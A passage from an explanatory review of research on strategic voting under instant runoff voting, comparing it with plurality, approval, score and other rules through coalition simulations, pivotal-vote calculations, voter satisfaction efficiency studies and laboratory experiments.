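Green-Armytage and his co-authors mention several ways to build some of these distinctions into the measure, including giving less weight to strategies that need a large coalition, might backfire or are easy for other voters to block. They kept the simple version because it needs no further assumptions and most other studies use it. On the alternative measures, compromising under IRV would still look like a serious weakness when it occurs, because it is safe and easy to explain. Some of the opportunities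 for strategy under approval voting would count for less, because the other camp can easily block them.

### Voters and candidates on one line

IRV's advantage shrinks when voters and candidates differ on only one issue, so that everyone stands somewhere on a line from left to right. Green-Armytage placed 99 voters and all the candidates at random positions on one or more issues and assumed that voters prefer the candidates closest to them.

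| Issues | Candidates | IRV | Maximin | Plurality | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 17.1% | 15.3% | 28.2% | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.5% | 18.7% | 22.9% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 3.1% | 19.8% | 21.2% | 47.2% | 46.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 73.3% | 74.2% | 84.9% | 96.1% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 44.1% | 59.7% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 18.5% | 48.6% | 73.6% | 85.1% | 91.7% |

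With three candidates, IRV's CM rate is more than five times as high when opinions lie on one line as when they span four issues. On one line, its rate is no longer lower than maximin's, but it is still well below those of approval and score voting. With six candidates on a line, a coalition could change the winner in almost three quarters of IRV elections. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014), which compares 22 voting systems, likewise finds that IRV and its variants are generally the most resistant but that this "seems to fail when the culture is single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite position on a line and likes candidates less the further they are from it on either side.

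The centre squeeze explains the change. When voters and candidates differ on only one issue, the candidate closest to the middle voter is the Condorcet winner, but two rivals, one on each side, can easily leave that candidate with few first-choice votes. With more issues, two rivals are less likely to take so many first-choice votes from a broadly liked candidate, who is therefore more likely to be a Super Condorcet Winner.

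A squeeze is also easy for voters to exploit, because the majority that prefers the squeezed candidate to the winner only has to rank that candidate first. IRV therefore lacks both kinds of protection in these elections, although the strategic voters would elect a candidate whom most voters prefer to the sincere winner.

Green-Armytage and his co-authors doubt that many real elections fit the one-line case. If every voter judged candidates by their distance on one line, only the two candidates at the ends could be anyone's last choice, and real rankings do not follow that pattern. The low CM rate in the 162 American elections also suggests that most of them were not close to the one-line case. But that rate is an average, and where a centrist regularly faces a strong candidate on each side, IRV's CM rate may be closer to the 17% in the first row than to the 3% in the third.

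## What one voter can gain when the result is uncertain

The CM rate is based on coalitions that know how others will vote, but a single voter knows this only roughly. This voter's incentive to vote insincerely depends on how much better an insincere ballot would do than a sincere one, averaged over the results that seem possible. That average gain is much smaller under IRV than under plurality, although the two main studies don't cover approval or score voting.

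As under approval voting, one ballot matters only in a near-tie, which political scientists call a pivotal event. Pivotal events are very rare in large elections, but the best ballot depends only on which are more likely than others.

### Twelve kinds of near-tie

With three candidates, plurality and approval voting have three pivotal events, one for each pair that could nearly tie for first place. IRV also has three in the final round, but one vote can change the winner in the first round too, by breaking a near-tie for last place. Each of the two nearly tied candidates would either win or lose a final against the third, which gives four combinations. The near-tie affects the outcome in all of them except the one where both would lose. Three combinations for each of the three pairs make nine pivotal events at the elimination stage, and twelve in all.

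In *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election*, Baltz (2025) extends the analysis to any number of candidates. He calls a ballot directly pivotal if a candidate wins because the voter ranked them, and indirectly pivotal if ranking one candidate makes a different one win. In one example, with invented votes for Alaska's 2022 House election, Sarah Palin wins if one last voter stays at home. If this voter ranks Chris Bye first, Nick Begich second and Palin third, Bye is no longer in last place and Begich is eliminated instead. Begich's votes then put Bye one vote ahead of Palin, who is eliminated next, and Bye loses the final to Mary Peltola, whom the voter didn't rank. If the ballot was honest, the voter preferred Palin to Peltola and would have done better by not voting.

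The political scientist Andrew Eggers wrote a software package, *pivotprobs*, that calculates how likely each event is. Its IRV example has 15,000 voters. With the candidates renamed L, C and R, these are the expected shares of each ballot:

| L, C, R | L, R, C | C, L, R | C, R, L | R, L, C | R, C, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

L and C can each expect 35% of first choices, and R 30%. C would probably beat either rival in the final round, by about 55% to 45% against L and 65% to 35% against R, but may not reach it.

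The voter does not know these shares exactly, so the package uses a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible division of the vote. A single number, the precision, sets how tightly the probability clusters around the expected shares. The example uses a precision of 85, which leaves about as much doubt as a random poll of 85 people. A candidate expected to get 35% could easily get 30% or 40%.

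Suppose a voter values a win for R at 10, C at 5 and L at 0. The table uses the package's probabilities to show what happens if this voter compromises by ranking C, R, L instead of R, C, L.

| Near-tie | Result | Times per million elections | Points gained or lost per million elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and C, final | L or C wins | 200 | 0 |
| L and R, final | L or R wins | 94 | 0 |
| C and R, final | C or R wins | 3 | −16 |
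| L and C, for last place | L wins if L survives, C if C does | 78 | +196 |
| L and C, for last place | R wins if L survives, C if C does | 78 | −196 |
| L and C, for last place | L wins if L survives, R if C does | under 1 | under 1 |
| L and R, for last place | L wins if L survives, R if R does | under 1 | under 1 |
| L and R, for last place | C wins if L survives, R if R does | under 1 | under 1 |
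| L and R, for last place | L wins if L survives, C if R does | 3 | −7 |
| C and R, for last place | C wins if C survives, R if R does | 16 | −80 |
| C and R, for last place | L wins if C survives, R if R does | 2 | −19 |
| C and R, for last place | C wins if C survives, L if R does | 200 | +998 |

Each entry in the last column multiplies the chance of an event by the change in value. In the last row, the sincere ballot keeps R in the race and L wins, while the compromise keeps C in the race and C wins. The compromise gains the voter 5 points about 200 times in a million. When L and C nearly tie for last place, the sincere ballot counts for neither, so C stays in half the time anyway and the compromise helps only in the other half.

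The compromise gains about 0.00088 points on average over a sincere ballot, which is tiny, as is the effect of any single ballot. In this example, a sincere ballot is worth about 0.00053 points more than staying at home, and the compromise is worth about 0.00141 more, over two and a half times as much. The gain comes almost entirely from the last row, the centre squeeze. Ranking R first is still better for the voter if a win for C is worth less than about 2 points.

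### Smaller gains than under plurality, for more voters

Eggers and Tobias Nowacki made calculations of this kind for about 220,000 respondents to 160 election surveys. They describe the work in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, a summary of their 2024 article *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting*. For each respondent, they calculated how much the expected value of the best ballot exceeds that of the sincere ballot, first under plurality and then under IRV. They measure a rule's susceptibility to strategic voting as the average of these differences, counting respondents who gain nothing as zero.

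They repeated the comparison with different levels of precision and varied how many of the other voters were strategic. The respondents' beliefs took this into account. Most earlier work, including the simulations of coalitions, assumed that everyone outside the strategic group votes sincerely and that the group knows how they will vote.

When respondents could forecast the result fairly precisely and few other voters were strategic, the average gain was about five times as high under plurality as under IRV. The gap widened when forecasts were vaguer and strategic voting was more common. The main conclusions also held when Eggers and Nowacki allowed the voting system to affect people's preferences or the number of parties.

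When forecasts were precise and other voters voted sincerely, a larger share of respondents could gain from strategic voting under IRV than under plurality. In some electorates, the share was much larger.

The two results are compatible because the average gain is the share of voters who can gain multiplied by the average amount those voters can gain. If 20% of voters could gain 10 units each under plurality, the average would be 2 units. If 25% could gain 1.6 units each under IRV, the average would be 0.4 units, a fifth as much.

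A voter can gain a lot from voting strategically under plurality, because a voter who abandons a hopeless candidate goes from no influence on the result to full influence. Under IRV, a sincere ballot usually transfers to one of the finalists anyway, so a strategic ballot helps only when the order of elimination is in doubt, and it may hurt the voter in other near-ties.

More people can gain under IRV because it also gives supporters of leading candidates opportunities to vote strategically. In the *pivotprobs* example, L is one of the two leaders on first choices. A voter who ranks L, R, C and values R at more than about 5.8 out of 10 can expect to gain by ranking R first, mainly because R may then eliminate C, who would probably beat L in the final. If R is worth 8 to this voter, the expected gain is about 0.00014 points, a sixth of what the compromising R voter gains. Under plurality, the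 same person would have little reason to abandon L.

Eggers and Nowacki found that these opportunities to gain by voting strategically tend to disappear as forecasts become less precise. In the table, ranking C first helps the R voter mainly because one of the twelve events is much more likely than most of the others. If all twelve seemed equally likely, the losses would outweigh the gains and the voter would do better to vote sincerely.

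Strategic voting by others has a similar effect. If half of the voters who rank R, C, L compromise, C's expected share of first choices rises to 45% and R's falls to 20%, so C is no longer in much danger of coming last. The remaining R voters then have almost nothing to gain by compromising too. Under plurality, by contrast, each supporter who deserts a trailing candidate gives the rest more reason to leave. This difference probably explains much of the widening gap between the two rules.

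So well-informed voters still have to think strategically under IRV, but they gain less by doing so. It may matter who these voters are. In *Who votes more strategically?*, Eggers and Vivyan found that in recent British elections, held under plurality, older voters were more strategic than younger ones and richer voters more strategic than poorer ones. If the same groups had the better forecasts under IRV, they would be the ones to find chances to benefit from a strategic vote, though they would gain less from each.

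In Baltz's simulations, a ballot had a similar chance of changing the winner under IRV and plurality, and he suggests that the two rules may offer similar strategic opportunities. This need not contradict the fivefold difference, because he compares voting with not voting, and a sincere ballot can also change the winner. A voter may be as likely to decide an IRV election as a plurality one and still have less to gain by voting insincerely. His simulated electorates are also highly stylised, with preferences either spread evenly or following a simple mathematical curve. His formula treats the results of successive rounds as independent, although in practice a candidate who is well ahead in one round is likely to be ahead in the next.

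### Neural networks with partial information

Eggers and Nowacki's respondents may be unsure about the result, but a computer works out their best ballot. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, distinguish the computational difficulty of working out the best ballot from the strategic difficulty of predicting what other people will do. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested both difficulties together by training neural networks to vote.

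The researchers trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes. Each handled one of eight voting rules and a fixed number of voters (5 to 21) and candidates (three to six). A network received the value that one voter placed on each candidate, together with one kind of information about the electorate. It then output a ranking, one of 720 when there were six candidates. During training it learned which rankings would have been best in thousands of simulated elections. The researchers generated the elections with random preferences, with voters who leaned towards a common ranking, or with voters and candidates placed at random on a two-dimensional political map.

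The information was always something a poll might reveal. The networks learned one of the following:

- each candidate's number of first choices
- the order of the candidates by first choices
- which candidate in each pair would win head to head
- the size of each head-to-head margin
- the order of those margins from smallest to largest
- who would win if everyone voted sincerely

Holliday and colleagues measured success by the average improvement over a sincere ballot, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst candidates. For comparison, they calculated what an ideal strategist who knew every ballot would gain.

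The ideal strategist gained more under IRV than under some of the other rules, but the networks gained little. Both gained a lot under Borda. IRV therefore resisted strategy in this test mostly because the networks could not recognise opportunities, not because there were few. Simulations of coalitions in American elections suggest the reverse, since few of those results could be changed at all. This difference is less surprising given that single voters in very small committees face many close eliminations, while coalitions in large electorates usually do not.

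The networks probably struggled under IRV because no single kind of information covered both halves of the count. First-choice totals show who is at risk of being eliminated first, but not where that candidate's votes will go. Head-to-head results identify the winner of each possible final without identifying the finalists. With six candidates, networks given only first-choice totals did not gain from strategic voting except under plurality and perhaps Borda. With head-to-head results, large enough networks gained something under all eight rules in two of the three types of election, but the gain under IRV remained small. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal strategist's gain grew, but the networks could capture a smaller fraction of it.

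Each network received only one kind of information, though, and a campaign could easily poll both first choices and head-to-head contests. The experiment does not show how well IRV would resist a strategist who had both kinds.

One result also suggests that a crude strategy can work. Networks that knew only who would win a sincere vote achieved 30–40% of the ideal strategist's gain under IRV. A voter who knows that their last choice is about to win can try an insincere ballot without risking a worse result, even without knowing how the eliminations will go. The same information was almost useless, or even harmful, under maximin and Split Cycle, which both always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one.

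These two rules were the least manipulable overall, ahead of IRV. On the two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not learn to profit from strategic voting under either of them. But in Green-Armytage's work, coalitions could change the winner more often under maximin than under IRV. A rule can evidently be hard for one poorly informed voter to exploit and still be vulnerable to a coalition that knows every ballot.

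The simulated elections were much smaller than those reformers usually have in mind, and how tied eliminations were handled noticeably affected IRV's results with three candidates and an even number of voters. The other voters were always sincere, so the study cannot show whether opportunities to gain by voting strategically shrink when everyone looks for them.

### The missing comparison with approval and score voting

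Eggers and Nowacki compared IRV only with plurality, and none of the eight rules in the neural-network study was approval or score voting. Neither study can therefore show whether one voter has more to gain under IRV than under approval or score voting. Plurality's poor result doesn't help answer this, because the voters with the most to gain under plurality are those who have to abandon their favourite, which approval and score voting never require.

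More recent work on uncertainty does not fill the gap. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) studies plurality voters who cannot put exact probabilities on the result. These voters weigh the lowest gain they could expect from switching candidates against the highest. The model implies that two voters with the same preferences and the same poll may vote differently because one is more cautious. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, simulates a wider range of rules, with and without strategic voters, but he measures which voters candidates have reason to appeal to, not what a voter gains. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren's measure of a pivotal voter's incentives, discussed below, is closer to the missing comparison.

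Eggers and Nowacki note that their method can be extended to other voting systems. The arithmetic would be easier for approval and score voting than for IRV. The harder problem is choosing which sincere ballot to measure the gain from.

The voter in Weber's example should approve only A if the likely contest is between A and B. Strategy gains this voter nothing if they would sincerely have approved A alone, but it gains 3 units, more than half the value of the best ballot, if they would sincerely have approved B as well. A survey that records only how people rank the candidates does not show which figure is right.

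Under score voting, the natural baseline is to give B a 5, which leaves the same voter 1.5 units worse off than exaggerating would. By this measure, a large share of score voters could probably gain by exaggerating. Whether the average gain would be larger than under IRV depends on how many people use the middle of the scale.

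## Simulations of how good the winner is when voters are strategic

The CM rate measures opportunities for strategic voting, not the damage it does. To measure the damage, researchers simulate elections in which people vote strategically and check how satisfied the voters are with the winner. Approval and score voting usually beat IRV in these simulations, although IRV does better by CM rate. But much of their lead comes from the strategies that researchers assign to IRV voters.

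### Measuring the quality of the winner

The simulations give each voter a number for each candidate, called a utility, which represents how satisfied the voter would be if that candidate won. Voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE) compares the winners with the best possible winners and with candidates picked at random:

VSE = (U<sub>winner</sub> − U<sub>random</sub>) / (U<sub>best</sub> − U<sub>random</sub>)

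Each U is an average over all voters and many simulated elections. A rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100%, one that picks at random scores 0%, and one that does worse than chance scores below 0%.

The earlier election with L, C and R illustrates the calculation for a single contest. L and R voters value their favourite at 10, C at 5 and the remaining candidate at 0. C voters value C at 10, their second choice at 4 and their last at 0. A candidate picked at random is worth 4.92 to the average voter.

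| Winner | Average utility | Shortfall from the best | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6.25 | 0 | 100% |
| L | 4.52 | 1.73 | −30% |
| R | 3.98 | 2.27 | −70% |

Older studies report the average shortfall itself, called Bayesian regret. The Center for Election Science converts it to VSE by dividing the rule's regret by the regret of a random winner and subtracting the result from 1. For L, VSE is 1 − 1.73/1.33, or −30%.

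These scores depend on how strongly voters feel, which a ranking does not record. If the L and R voters valued C at 2 instead of 5, nobody's ranking would change and C would still be the Condorcet winner. But C's average utility would fall to 4.00, L would become the best candidate, and IRV would score 100% for electing L. So whether a centre squeeze counts as a failure depends on the utilities the researcher assumes.

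VSE also doesn't measure how often the right candidate wins, although Equal Vote's *Election Accuracy* describes it that way. A rule that always elected a close second-best candidate would score nearly 100%.

*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984), an early comparison, tested seven systems with honest voters. It measured the average utility of the winner and how often each system elected the Condorcet winner. In the five-candidate results that Accurate Democracy reproduces, IRV elected the Condorcet winner 78–97% of the time when candidates were spread as widely as voters, but only 34–72% of the time when they were half as spread out, with several crowded into the centre. Approval voting did so 74–84% of the time in the first case and 73–82% in the second.

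### Smith's simulations

In *Range voting*, the mathematician Warren Smith (2000) added strategic voters. He compared about 30 systems in 144 settings, with two to five candidates and 5 to 200 voters. Utilities were either random or depended partly on how much the voter and candidate agreed on political issues.

In Smith's simulations, honest score voters stretched their utilities to fill the scale, and honest approval voters approved every candidate they rated above average. Strategic voters knew which two candidates led the polls. Under approval and score voting, they gave the maximum to every candidate they rated above the midpoint between these two frontrunners, and the minimum to the rest. Under IRV, they ranked the frontrunner they preferred first, the other last, and the remaining candidates in honest order between them.

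Shentrup, in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, converts two of Smith's five-candidate results to the VSE scale:

| Rule and voters | Random utilities, 20 voters | Two issues, 50 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Score, honest | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Approval, honest | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Score and approval, strategic | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| IRV, honest | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| Plurality, honest | 67.6% | 62.3% |
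| IRV, strategic | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| Plurality, strategic | 39.1% | 39.2% |

Strategic score and approval voting share a row because strategic score voters use only the top and bottom of the scale. For comparison, a majority vote between two candidates scored only about 81% with random utilities and 20 voters, because a majority with weak preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones.

Score voting had the lowest regret in all 144 settings, whether voters were honest or strategic. Its lead shrank when Smith made voters badly mistaken about how much they would like each candidate. With 200 such voters and five candidates, his regret figures imply a VSE of 26% for honest score voting, 22% for honest IRV, 22% for strategic score and approval voting, and 11% for strategic IRV.

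Reformers have relied heavily on these numbers. The Center for Election Science's *Research Hub* calls them "real figures of voting method performance". Smith later became a campaigner, co-founding the Center for Range Voting in 2005, according to *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems*.

### Why strategic IRV matched strategic plurality

Strategic IRV and strategic plurality both score 39.07% in the first column before rounding. Smith proved that this match follows from the strategy. If every voter ranks one of two frontrunners first, the other candidates get no first-place votes. Barring a tie, one frontrunner then has more than half the vote and wins in the first round, before IRV eliminates anyone or transfers a ballot. The result is the same as under plurality when everybody votes for the frontrunner they prefer.

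The score is so low because Smith chose the frontrunners without regard to the voters' preferences. He always named candidates 1 and 2, and since he generated all candidates in the same way, this amounted to picking two at random. A majority vote between two randomly chosen candidates, which his table also includes, has the same VSE of 39.07%. With five candidates, the best one is a frontrunner only 40% of the time, and in the other 60% of elections the strategy prevents that candidate from winning. With three candidates, the best one is a frontrunner two thirds of the time, and strategic IRV scores 54%.

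Approval and score voters had the same meaningless polls, but their strategy let them support other candidates too. Someone who liked candidate 4 better than both frontrunners gave the maximum to both candidate 4 and the frontrunner they preferred, so a widely liked outsider could still win. This is an advantage of approval and score voting if voters are convinced that only two candidates matter.

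Smith called the match with plurality "very damning testimony" against IRV and four other systems, but for IRV this holds only if voters behave as he assumed. Eggers and Nowacki found that voters have much less to gain from strategy on average under IRV than under plurality, so they have little reason to use the same strategy under both.

Some IRV voters may still do so out of habit, as the Center for Election Science expects. Smith assumes that all of them do, so the figure is a worst case rather than a forecast.

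### Quinn's simulated polls

In 2017 the statistician Jameson Quinn published new simulations and introduced the VSE scale for them. Equal Vote says he was then vice chair of the Center for Election Science and that in 2020 he joined the board of the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR voting.

Quinn listed his changes to Smith's method in *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, an online discussion that Kearns (2017) started about how the new measure differed from Bayesian regret. The most important change concerned polls. Quinn's program takes each candidate's result in an honest vote and adds random error as large as the typical spread between candidates. Quinn (2017) explains in *Simplified VSE graph* that the two leaders in this poll are usually the true leaders, and otherwise are usually among the top three of the six candidates.

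His voters were also more lifelike: they formed clusters with similar opinions on related issues, and different issues could divide them differently. In almost half of the elections, the Condorcet winner also had the most first choices, so any reasonable rule should elect a good winner. About 9% were centre squeezes, the type of election that IRV handles worst.

Equal Vote reports that VSE ranged from 80% to 91% for IRV and from 71% to 86% for plurality, depending on how many voters were strategic. Readers discussing Quinn's graph pointed out two surprising results. One was that approval voting did very well when everyone was strategic, slightly better with an even mix of honest and strategic voters, and much worse when everyone was honest. The other was that plurality did substantially better than IRV when everyone was strategic.

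Quinn explained that strategic approval voting works like approval voting with a runoff. An honest poll identifies the leading candidates, and voters then set their cutoffs to choose between them. Strategy based on even partly accurate polls can therefore improve the result. This contradicts the lesson William Poundstone drew from Smith's work, quoted in *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*, that every system does better with honest voters.

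The plurality results also support this. IRV never scored below 80%, so strategic plurality must have scored above 80%, compared with 39% in Smith's five-candidate tables. The two programs also differ in other ways, but in both, strategic voters under plurality do much the same thing: they abandon weak candidates and choose between the leaders. When polls are informative, this amounts to a majority vote between two good candidates.

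IRV does poorly with fully strategic voters for a different reason, which is that Quinn's strategy for IRV assumes nobody else is voting strategically. If several candidates could beat the honest IRV winner and everyone uses the strategy, the least popular of them wins. Quinn thought this was unlikely in reality, because "normal humans would never think of the strategy I'm using for IRV". The bottom of IRV's range is therefore probably unrealistic, and the upper part is a better guide.

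His simulations also recorded how often a strategy helped the voters who used it and how often it backfired. It helped about 2.6 times as often as it backfired under approval voting, 2.7 times under IRV, 3 times under score voting and 17 times under plurality. On this measure, IRV barely differs from approval and score voting, which coalitions can manipulate far more often.

### The 2023 version

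Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, revised both the simulated voters and their strategies. The paper declares Wolk's role as executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition as a conflict of interest. It also states that Quinn's early work on the models came before serious campaigning for STAR, and that he had expected that work to support a different family of rules.

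Each main test used 10,000 simulated electorates with six candidates and either 101 or 5,001 voters. Voters could estimate each candidate's chance of winning from a preliminary approval poll, which had a typical error of 5% of the electorate. Under approval voting, voters who used the poll approved every candidate they preferred to the average outcome they expected.

IRV voters used a subtler strategy than in Smith's program. They calculated the average utility they expected from the election, weighting each candidate's utility by that candidate's chance of winning. They then multiplied each candidate's chance of winning by the candidate's utility minus this average, and ranked candidates by the result. They kept any candidates with negative results in honest order at the bottom, and never buried anyone. Suppose an R voter, who values R at 10, C at 5 and L at 0, gives R a 10% chance and C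 and L 45% each. The expected average is 3.25. R gets 0.1 × 6.75, or about 0.68, and C gets 0.45 × 1.75, or about 0.79, so the voter compromises by ranking C first. If R's chance rises to 15% and the other two share the rest equally, the voter ranks R first.

Even so, IRV voters did worse on average with the strategy than with honest voting. Using the poll helped voters under approval and plurality, and it made the winner better under every rule where it helped voters. STAR and a Condorcet method had the highest VSE overall. The paper did not test plain score voting, so evidence about it comes mainly from the older simulations.

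### What the deciding voter gains

Wolk and colleagues also measured incentives, which allows a comparison between IRV and approval voting that the work on individual voters lacks. They took a group of voters who might use a certain strategy and changed their ballots one at a time, starting with the voters who had the most to gain, until the winner changed. They then measured what the voter who changed the result gained or lost, as a share of the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate. Elections in which the winner never changed counted as zero.

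In the example with L, C and R, C leads L by 55 approvals to 40. If the 20 L voters who also approve C withdraw that approval one by one, L overtakes C at the sixteenth. For that voter, the winner's value rises from 5 to 10, and an average candidate is worth 5, so the gain is 100%. Under IRV, the sixth R voter to compromise changes the winner from L to C and also gains 5 points, or 100%. The measure therefore depends directly on how much the deciding voter gains, but only indirectly on how many people have to join in.

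Averaged over all the simulated elections, the most rewarding strategy had these values:

| Rule | Most rewarding strategy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Vote for a frontrunner instead of one's favourite | 14% |
| Approval | Set the cutoff between the two frontrunners | 10% |
| IRV | Rank a frontrunner above one's favourite | 3% |
| STAR | Exaggerate scores but keep candidates in order | 2% |

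By this measure, voters gain more than three times as much from strategy under approval voting as under IRV. The true gap may be larger, because the IRV figure compares strategic ballots with honest ones, while the approval figure apparently compares them with ballots that already take account of polls. This supports FairVote's view that approval voters have more reason to be strategic, even though the researchers have ties to a rival campaign. But approval voters get their 10% by changing how far down their honest ranking they approve candidates, while IRV voters get their 3% by ranking their favourite lower.

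Wolk and colleagues repeated the tests with other voter models, with 3, 9 and 12 candidates, and with perfectly accurate polls. They describe the results as broadly similar.

### Bad polls and one-sided strategy

Approval voting's good results with strategic voters depend partly on the polls. In the discussion with Quinn, Smith defended his arbitrary frontrunners by arguing that candidates become frontrunners through fame, money or a party's nomination, which have little to do with what an honest poll would find. Quinn replied that an honest poll with errors is a reasonable approximation, because voters who take a famous candidate seriously must still decide whether they like that candidate. Smith agreed that Quinn's approach was better in principle, and pointed out that it turns into Smith's approach as the poll's errors grow.

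The two sets of simulations can therefore serve as rough limits. When polls carry no information, strategy lowers approval voting's VSE by about 7 points and score voting's by about 18 in Smith's five-candidate tables. When polls are moderately accurate, strategy raises approval voting's VSE. In *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games*, which studies other rules, Emery and Wilson similarly suggest that widespread strategic voting may benefit society, but only if voters know enough about each other.

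Other researchers have found smaller effects for approval voting. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, summarise simulations by Lehtinen in which voters had imperfect information about three candidates. Strategic voting raised the share of plurality elections won by the candidate with the highest total utility from about 35% to as much as 95%, but it made very little difference under approval voting.

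All these results could be misleading if one camp is more strategic than the other. In the example, approval voting elects C when everyone votes honestly, and VSE is 100%. If only the L voters are strategic, L wins and VSE falls to −30%. If the R voters respond by approving C, VSE returns to 100%.

*Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters*, from Smith's website, reports that score voting still had less regret than IRV in simulations designed to make this problem severe, but gives no figures. In *STAR voting*, Smith says his earlier mixed simulations chose strategic voters essentially by coin toss. That method cannot test the objection, because it makes both camps equally strategic. If half the voters in the example were strategic, about 10 L voters would stop approving C, about 12 R voters would start, and C would win easily.

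Quinn simulated elections in which only the runner-up's supporters were strategic. He doubted that this would happen often, since the other side would probably notice and retaliate. But he added that the possibility still matters, because a side that thinks it can win this way is more likely to try.

About 7% of his elections were Burr dilemmas, which he calls chicken dilemmas. He also acknowledged that his program sets in advance which voters will be strategic, so voters cannot react to what they expect their allies to do. The simulations therefore probably understate the problem these dilemmas pose for approval and score voting.

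STAR's runoff is meant to limit one-sided strategy. If the L voters cut C's score to 0, L leads C by 452 points to 425 and wins under score voting. Under STAR, L and C go to the runoff, where C wins by 60 votes to 40.

### Simulations from 2026

Newer simulations do not yet test strategic voting any better. *Electoral Systems Simulator* assumes that everyone votes honestly, which it lists as a limitation. McCune and Wilson let some IRV voters rank only one candidate, but not vote strategically in other ways. They found that IRV seldom elects the candidate with the lowest total utility. The highest rate was 21.2%, in an extremely polarised electorate with incomplete ballots.

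The blogger eigentaylor's interactive simulator, *A Satisficing Voter Model*, adds voters who are unsure of their own preferences or too tired to complete a ballot. Fatigue harms approval voting less than ranked or scored ballots, because an approval voter who has considered about half the candidates has usually found everyone worth approving. The simulator's strategic mode uses Quinn's strategies plus Laslier's leader rule. In that mode, approval, score, STAR and Condorcet voting appear nearly perfect under ideal conditions, but eigentaylor warns that this may be a bug.

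### Why the coalition studies favour IRV

The coalition simulations test whether any group could change the winner to its advantage, while VSE measures how good the winner is after people have voted. A rule can do badly on one measure and well on the other. Ianovski and colleagues describe a study of the Borda count, using Irish election data, in which a group with partial information was often very likely to be able to change the result. Yet the loss to the other voters was never more than 5%, because the group could usually elect only a candidate who was already popular.

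The two kinds of study also make opposite assumptions about how much strategy people use. In a coalition study, one group votes strategically only when it will gain, and nobody responds. This counts against approval voting, where other voters could easily respond. In most VSE simulations with strategic voters, a fixed share of the electorate follows an assigned strategy whether or not it helps them. This counts against IRV, where a crude strategy often fails and honest voting may be better. Durand's estimate of the worst damage coalitions could do does measure the quality of the winner, and IRV had among the smallest losses. But this estimate also assumes that nobody responds.

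The results depend on how voters are modeled, even when everyone votes honestly. Approval voting's VSE is 7 to 8 points higher than IRV's in Smith's two tables, but in elections that Green-Armytage and colleagues built from German surveys, the two rules elected the best-rated candidate almost equally often.

Comparing honest voters under each rule, or strategic voters under each rule, can also be unfair if the rules lead people to behave differently. Terrill Bouricius, who supports IRV and wrote to Smith from a FairVote address, argued that voters without good polls would rank honestly and that IRV would then work well. Smith answered that approval voters without polls could approve every candidate they considered above average, and that this gave better results than honest IRV in every setting except some with only five voters.

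But many elections have polls, and approval voters have more reason to act on them. If approval voters act on polls while IRV voters rank honestly, approval voting's lead almost disappears in Smith's five-candidate tables. It scores 79.0% to IRV's 78.5% with random utilities, and 77.0% to 76.3% with two issues. With three candidates and random utilities, honest IRV is slightly ahead, by 80.0% to 79.3%. Approval voting has the 40-point lead shown in Smith's strategic rows only if IRV voters abandon their favourites as readily as plurality voters do and the polls are worthless.

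## Laboratory and survey experiments with real voters

Researchers who simulate elections have to assume how willing IRV voters are to rank another candidate above their favourite, and experiments can test that assumption. In a laboratory, researchers pay each participant an amount that depends on who wins, so the researchers know everyone's true preferences and can recognise an insincere ballot. In a survey, they ask people to vote for real politicians under several rules, but the result has no consequences.

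Voters in laboratory experiments voted strategically when it was simple to do so. Under IRV, they mostly failed to find the best ballot, but they did not always vote honestly instead, and honest ballots did not always elect good winners.

### Four rules with the same preferences

The most direct comparison comes from Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*. They ran 23 sessions with 734 people in Paris, Lille and Montreal, usually in groups of 21 but sometimes in groups of about 63. Five candidates stood on a line from 0 to 20: A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. Each participant received a position on the line and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner. A voter at 11 earned 19 if C won, 17 if D won and 15 if B won.

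Participants knew how the voters' positions were spread but could not communicate. They voted four times in a row under each rule, saw the results after every election, and then received new positions for the next rule. One election, drawn at random at the end, determined their pay. All sessions used plurality and two-round voting. Six Paris sessions then added approval voting, and four added IRV.

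The researchers compared the ballots with two models. In the sincere model, people vote according to their own payments and ignore everyone else. In the strategic model, they choose the ballot with the highest expected payment, given a nearly correct forecast of how the others will vote. For approval voting, the strategic model is Laslier's leader rule. The table shows how often each model predicted ballots correctly in the first and fourth elections of a series.

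| Rule | Elections C won | Sincere model | Strategic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 45 of 92 | 68.7% → 44.7% | 53.8% → 86.7% |
| Two-round | 51 of 92 | 74.3% → 54.9% | 53.8% → 63.2% |
| Approval | 19 of 24 | no single prediction | 86.7% → 87.4% |
| IRV | 0 of 16 | 95.7% → 88.5% | not calculated |

The rows use different units. For plurality and two-round voting, the percentages are shares of votes. For approval voting, they are shares of decisions about whether to approve a candidate, and for IRV, shares of pairs of candidates that voters ranked in honest order. The 87% for approval voting is less impressive than the 87% for plurality because participants withheld approval in 63% of decisions, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right that often. The leader rule still did much better than that from the first election onwards, and it rarely required dishonesty. Approval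 voters put a candidate ahead of one they liked better in only 1.5% of possible cases.

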